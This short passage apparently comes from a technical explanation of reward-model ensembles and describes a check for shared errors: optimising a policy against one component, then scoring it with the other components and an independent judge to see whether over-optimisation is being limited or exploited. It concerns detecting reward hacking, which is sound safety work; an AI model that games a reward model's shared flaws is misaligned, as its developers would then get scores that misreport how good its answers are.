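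Before relying on a combination, a developer can check for shared errors by optimising a policy against one component, then scoring its responses with the other components and with a separate judge that has different training data and a different pretrained network. If the other components' scores fall as the first one's rises, they can help limit over-optimisation of the first. If all the components' scores rise while the judge's falls, the components share a flaw that adding more models of the same kind will not remove.
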